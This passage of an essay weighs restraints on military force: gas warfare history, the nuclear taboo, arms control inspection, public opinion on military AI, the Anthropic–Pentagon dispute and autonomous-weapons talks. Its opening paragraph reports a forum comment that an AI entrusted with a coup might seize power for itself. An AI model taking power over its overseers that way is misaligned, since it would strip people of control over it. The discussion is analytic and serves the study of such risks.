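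Wider access to the best models could let more people misuse them for cyberattacks or weapons. Sharing the models with courts, legislators and auditors would reduce the risk of a coup without releasing them to everybody, but each additional institution would give spies another place to steal them from.

A reader commenting on a summary of the coup paper on LessWrong, an online forum, pointed out another risk. People who staged a coup with AI would have to trust it with the seizure of power, and they would have few human forces to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could take power for itself. A ruler who understood this would face much the same dilemma as with soldiers, since any force strong enough to defeat his opponents might also be strong enough to remove him. The risk might deter a cautious ruler, but someone who was about to lose power anyway might accept it.

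## What has restrained the use of new weapons

Obedient machines would remove one obstacle to using force, but a government that can use a weapon may still decide not to. The argument's fourth premise is that concern for other people's welfare won't be what stops it. That is hard to test, because a frightened government and a scrupulous one can behave in the same way. It helps to distinguish four restraints by whom each should protect:

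- Fear of retaliation protects opponents who can hit back.
- Military uselessness protects everyone, but only until somebody finds a use for the weapon.
- A moral norm should protect even people who have no means of defending themselves.
- Opposition from voters, courts, employees or suppliers protects whoever those people care about.

Concern for welfare can restrain use only through the last two. Poison gas is the best case for telling the four apart, because governments have had it for more than a century and have used it against some enemies but not others.

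### Gas in Flanders and Ethiopia

In 1899, before anyone had a usable gas weapon, a peace conference in The Hague produced a declaration against projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany accepted the declaration, but on 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the Allied trenches. German officials argued that the declaration did not cover the attack because the gas came from cylinders rather than projectiles.

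The gas opened a gap several kilometres wide, but the German army had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Britain replied with chlorine at Loos that September, and some of it drifted back over British troops. By the end of the war gas had killed about 90,000 people, roughly 1 per cent of the soldiers who died, and injured around a million. Gas never decided a campaign, because both sides soon had masks and attackers had to cross the ground they had contaminated.

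The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their manufacture. Many governments joined on condition that they could reply in kind, which turned the ban into a promise not to use these weapons first. In the United States, the army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans and the chemical industry lobbied the Senate against the protocol, and the Senate did not approve it until 1974.

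Italy had ratified the protocol by 1928, and Ethiopia joined in 1935. That December, Italian aircraft began dropping mustard-gas bombs on Ethiopian troops, and later sprayed them with the liquid. Mustard gas burns the skin, so a mask alone is poor protection, and many Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot. Gas had achieved little against prepared armies, but it was very useful against the Ethiopians. The League of Nations had imposed sanctions over the invasion, but they excluded oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936.

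Mussolini's government denied using gas in Ethiopia, and Italy's defence ministry did not admit it until 1996. The denials suggest that the norm against gas had made its use embarrassing, but the norm did not protect the Ethiopians.

### Why the armies of Europe did not gas each other

Italy went to war with Britain four years after conquering Ethiopia, but did not use gas against British forces, which had gas of their own. Japan used gas many times in China, which could hardly retaliate in kind, but almost never against American or British forces. Apart from a few reported local incidents, no army used gas on European battlefields during the Second World War.

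Germany had the most to gain from using gas in the Second World War, because it had made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have. But in 1943 one of Hitler's leading chemists told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably knew how to make nerve agents too. Churchill had promised the year before to treat a gas attack on Russia as an attack on Britain, and Allied bombers could reach German cities more easily each year. Moral objections cannot explain why Hitler did not use gas against the Allies, because his government was murdering millions of people with it in the camps.

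Churchill had fewer scruples about gas than his public statements implied. In July 1944 he asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of using it on a large scale against German cities. They advised against using gas because it would invite retaliation and probably would not win the war.

All this favours deterrence as the explanation. The best reply comes from the political scientist Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He points out that Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each could retaliate, so the threat of retaliation does not by itself explain why they held back from using gas. Price argues that governments had come to treat gas as a category apart. Soldiers had once denounced firearms and submarines as dishonourable too, but those became ordinary weapons, whereas the Hague declaration had set gas apart in law before armies were accustomed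 to using it. Leaders therefore saw the first use of gas as a grave political decision, and expected their enemies to see it the same way.

Another political scientist, Jeffrey Legro, gives more weight to the armed forces. In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) he argues that most armies thought gas did not suit the way they wanted to fight, so they prepared for it badly. Air forces had built their doctrine around bombing, and they pressed for permission to bomb.

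Price's account and the deterrence account can be combined. A threat to retaliate works better when both sides know exactly what would trigger it. A ban on gas is clear, whereas a ban on bombing civilians leaves room to argue about whether a railway yard was a legitimate target or whether the bombs hit civilians by accident. On this view, the norm made deterrence work between Britain and Germany, but could not replace it in Ethiopia, which could not retaliate in kind against Italy.

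America's decision not to use gas in the Pacific war is harder to explain by deterrence, because by 1945 Japan had little ability to harm Americans with gas. The United States was not bound by the Geneva Protocol, and Japan had already used gas in China. Even so, President Franklin Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that America would use gas only in retaliation, calling it a weapon that civilised opinion had outlawed.

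American officers disagreed about whether to keep that promise. The Chemical Warfare Service wanted to use gas, and in May 1945 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested trying it on the last pockets of Japanese resistance so that his men would not have to storm them. Admiral William Leahy, the president's military adviser, firmly opposed the idea. In a poll that June, about 40 per cent of Americans supported using gas if it would save American soldiers' lives. The war ended before the planned invasion of Japan forced a decision, so nobody can tell how long the restraint would have lasted.

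The Japanese case is still the best evidence that a norm against gas protected an enemy who could not retaliate. But in the same months the American air force burned Tokyo and dozens of other Japanese cities, so the norm protected the Japanese much less than concern for their welfare would have.

### Iraq and Syria

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983 and added nerve agents the next year. Iran had almost no chemical weapons to retaliate with. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks, but the Security Council's response was mild, and the United States went on helping Iraq because it feared an Iranian victory more than Iraq's use of gas. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people, most of them civilians.

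In the war over Kuwait three years later, Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons against the American-led coalition. Secretary of State James Baker had warned Iraq that America would take vengeance if it did. Fear may not be the whole explanation, because bombing had also disrupted Iraq's supply lines. But within weeks of the ceasefire, Iraqi helicopters dropped sarin bombs on rebels at Karbala, according to the American inspectors who searched the country after 2003. Saddam's earlier restraint therefore seems to have depended on whom he was fighting.

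Syria's government killed hundreds of people, and perhaps more than 1,400, with sarin in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013. The victims had no chemical weapons to retaliate with, but the United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans possession as well as use. It then surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. Government forces went on to use chlorine, and in April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin in Khan Shaykhun.

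| Government with gas | Opponent | What the opponent could do in return | Use of gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 1915 | France and Britain | Reply with gas, after some months | Yes |
| Italy, 1935–36 | Ethiopia | Very little | Yes |
| Japan, 1937–45 | China | Very little | Yes |
| Germany, 1939–45 | Britain, America and the Soviet Union | Reply with gas | Almost none in battle |
| United States, 1945 | Japan | Very little to Americans | No |
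| Iraq, 1983–88 | Iran | Very little | Yes |
| Iraq, 1991 | American-led coalition | Remove the government, or use nuclear weapons | No |
| Syria, 2013–18 | Rebels and civilians | Nothing, except through foreign help | Yes |

The opponent's ability to retaliate fits six of the eight cases. The exceptions are Germany in 1915 and America in 1945. Germany's commanders probably underestimated how quickly the Allies could copy its new weapon. Because all eight cases are well known, the table probably understates how often norms or indifference protected weak opponents.

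### The nuclear taboo and its critics

Countries have been more restrained in using nuclear weapons against weaker enemies. Since 1945 the United States has fought North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq without using them, although none of those countries could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that deterrence can't fully explain this. She describes how American officials increasingly came to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable, first because they expected the public and allies to be outraged, and later because many officials felt the same way.

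The alternatives to her explanation are fairly strong. North Korea and North Vietnam had nuclear-armed friends for at least part of those wars. In 1966, scientists who studied the use of small nuclear weapons in Vietnam for the Pentagon concluded that the weapons would achieve little in the jungle, and that nuclear weapons supplied by the Soviets could do much more damage to crowded American bases. The 1991 war against Iraq is better evidence for a taboo, but America was winning it easily without nuclear weapons.

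Experiments suggest that the public's commitment to the nuclear taboo is weak. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half preferred it when it was twice as likely to succeed. In a later experiment, Sagan and Valentino found that a clear majority would approve of killing two million Iranian civilians with a nuclear weapon to save 20,000 American soldiers.

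Survey respondents don't bear a president's responsibility, and Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about officials. But a president who wanted to break the nuclear taboo in a war with heavy casualties might meet little resistance from voters.

### Why governments rarely agree to limit arms

A treaty can turn an uncertain norm into a rule that inspectors check. Governments could save a great deal of money by agreeing to have fewer weapons, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) attributes this to the problem of inspection. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to catch cheating, but what its inspectors learn, such as where the weapons are and how well they work, would also help it attack. A deal is possible only if inspectors can verify compliance without learning enough to endanger the side they inspect.

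A simplified example shows how the room for a deal can vanish. Suppose a treaty would save each of two rivals 3 units. A state that cheats gains 9 if inspectors miss it. If they catch it, the treaty collapses and it gains nothing. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. Honesty pays if

3 ≥ 9 × (1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 2/3

Closer inspection also exposes more secrets. If the harm from exposure is 3 × *p*, inspections good enough to deter cheating do each side a harm of 2, which is less than the 3 it saves by signing, so both sign. If the harm is 6 × *p*, the same inspections do a harm of 4, and neither side will accept them. Neither would accept a *p* above 1/2, and at that level each side can still gain by cheating.

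Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disarmament of Iraq after 1991, in the arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Saddam obstructed inspectors partly because what they learned could help the United States bomb or overthrow him. The Soviet Union and the United States limited missile launchers in 1972, when satellites could count silos without anyone visiting them. That year they also signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme.

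The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has inspectors, and its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023. Gas mattered little to the security of the major powers by the 1990s, and inspectors could watch workers burn old mustard gas shells without learning how to defeat the country that owned them. The two explanations for restraint overlap because the weapons that armies value least are also the easiest to inspect.

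AI looks close to the worst case for arms control. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that control is hardest when inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian versions of a technology, and when the technology is so deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces that inspecting it would reveal much else about them. Both are true of AI. A software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that chooses its own targets, without any change that would show in a photograph. To rule this out, an inspector would have to read the software, which could also reveal how to jam or deceive the drone.

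Counting chips or datacentres would expose less but also verify less. It could help verify a limit on the largest training runs, but not a rule about how an army uses a model it already has. Researchers are working on devices that would confirm what a chip had computed without revealing the model itself. If these devices proved reliable, inspectors could again check enough to verify an agreement without learning too much, but no government has yet relied on one for its security.

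### What the public would accept

Strong enough public opposition could restrain military AI without inspectors, but the largest recent study suggests that most people do not object to it in general. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

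Three of the uses were not lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human intervention. In every country, people on average preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous system lowest. But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

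People's general opinions about AI best predicted their answers. Support for military uses of AI rose by 0.45 points for each extra point people gave AI when rating its benefit to society. More hawkish people were also more supportive. People who agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were about as supportive of the six uses overall as people who disagreed, but they were more opposed to the fully autonomous system.

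Unexpectedly, people who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Some may have reasoned that their country can't go without a dangerous technology, which is how the security dilemma would look to a voter. Jungherr and colleagues could not confirm this because they surveyed people only once. They also note that they asked about a defensive autonomous system, and expect that principled opposition would have been more strongly linked to people's answers if they had asked about an offensive weapon.

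Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of using autonomous weapons.

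If attitudes to autonomous weapons respond to the expected error rate, more accurate weapons could become more acceptable to people, which would make public opinion a weaker restraint over time. Chinese respondents were relatively favourable in both studies, but people who live under censorship may answer such questions cautiously. Neither study measured whether anyone would vote against a government or join a protest over military AI.

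### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can refuse to allow certain uses of its technology even if voters don't object to them. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this arrangement collapsed.

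In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

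In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave separate reasons for the two refusals. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's models too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help make them more reliable.

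Anthropic therefore objected to only some military uses of AI. It did not object to foreign intelligence work, and its limit on surveillance protected only Americans. It also had no technical way to enforce either limit. The court found that the restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told defence contractors not to do business with it. The Pentagon nevertheless wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it found replacements. Because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

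In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statute. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. Most of it rested on a claim, which the government later dropped, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), each of Lin's three grounds would have been enough by itself, and she refused the government even a short delay.

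The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the case about the other statute. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges declined in April to suspend the Pentagon's decision during "an active military conflict" and upheld it on 25 September. The vote was two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of its motives.

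The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies can still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

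Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the armed forces to respect its limits. Judge Lin said that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. The case is about how far the government may go in punishing a company that refuses. A company that expects ruin is less likely to refuse, and Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But refusal stops a military use only if no competent rival will take the work. Palantir took over Maven after Google left, and OpenAI's and xAI's models are now on GenAI.mil.

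A refusal can still cause delay and attract publicity. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their own names, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did retired senior officers. If only a few people can build the best systems and they share the same objections, they have more power than a single company does.

### Rules on human control

Armed forces also set their own rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but they are allowed to approve them.

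Such wording leaves a lot for the people who apply it to interpret. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. One officer could think that choosing the area and hour of an attack is sufficient judgement, while another would want to see each target.

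Britain has a similar rule. Its 2022 policy opposes weapons that work without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that could allow a commander to set limits in advance and let the weapon choose targets within them. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to define autonomous weapons to make clear what the policy covered, but the government declined. Ministers may be able to stop requiring a person to select each target by reinterpreting the policy, without repealing it.

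Rules also need people to enforce them. The Pentagon has cut most of the staff of its testing office and of the teams that worked to prevent civilian harm, but it has not abolished the rules they helped enforce. A commander can still ask for a review of a target or a weapon, but fewer experts are available to do one. The civilian harm teams mostly protected foreigners, who can't vote in American elections, which may be why cutting the teams carried little political risk.

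The United States and China agreed on one rule in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can verify that the other is complying. The promise is believable mainly because a government that handed that decision to a machine would endanger itself.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's members make decisions by consensus. Before their review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged governments to set a one-year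 deadline for negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

The UN experts on autonomous weapons gave themselves two years, without committing to a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they will develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations.

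Russia dragged out UN talks on autonomous weapons to prevent stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules either, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were prepared to accept one, although its army depends on drones more than almost any other. It may have thought that a ban on the least controllable weapons would not cover its own.

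The majority could negotiate a treaty in another forum, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did. They concluded the Ottawa Convention of 1997 without the major powers, and many countries that never joined also stopped buying or laying mines. But critics would have trouble naming violators of a ban on autonomous weapons, because nobody can recognise a forbidden weapon by sight, as they can a mine, and outsiders often can't establish how much a person was involved in a particular attack. International humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapon they use, so a new treaty would have to add a requirement that observers could check.

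### Whom the restraints have protected

Mines also show how a norm can fail among governments that sincerely accepted it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all democracies, had given up mines when they felt safe, but in 2025 they began leaving the Ottawa Convention because they feared a Russian invasion. Limits on AI are likely to face this kind of pressure from the start, since the governments that most want AI already regard one another as threats.

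Fear of retaliation has been the most dependable restraint, but only between opponents who could hurt each other. It protected Britain from German nerve gas and the Gulf War coalition from Iraq's. It did not protect Ethiopians or Kurds except when a stronger country threatened to act for them. Nor are people without masks or jammers protected by a weapon's uselessness against a well-equipped army, because the same weapon may work very well against them.

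Norms against using certain weapons have sometimes protected the weak. The norm against nuclear weapons is the best example, and America's decision not to use gas against the Japanese is a more doubtful one. In both cases the forbidden weapon was easy to recognise, and the government had other ways to fight. The most important uses of military AI, by contrast, are hard to see, and armies expect to depend on them. Opposition at home has helped foreigners only when people there took up their cause, as campaigners against forced labour in the Congo did.

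The fourth premise is therefore wrong if it means that concern for welfare never restrains anyone. But when that concern has restrained governments, it has usually stopped them from using a particular weapon while leaving them free to kill the same people with another.
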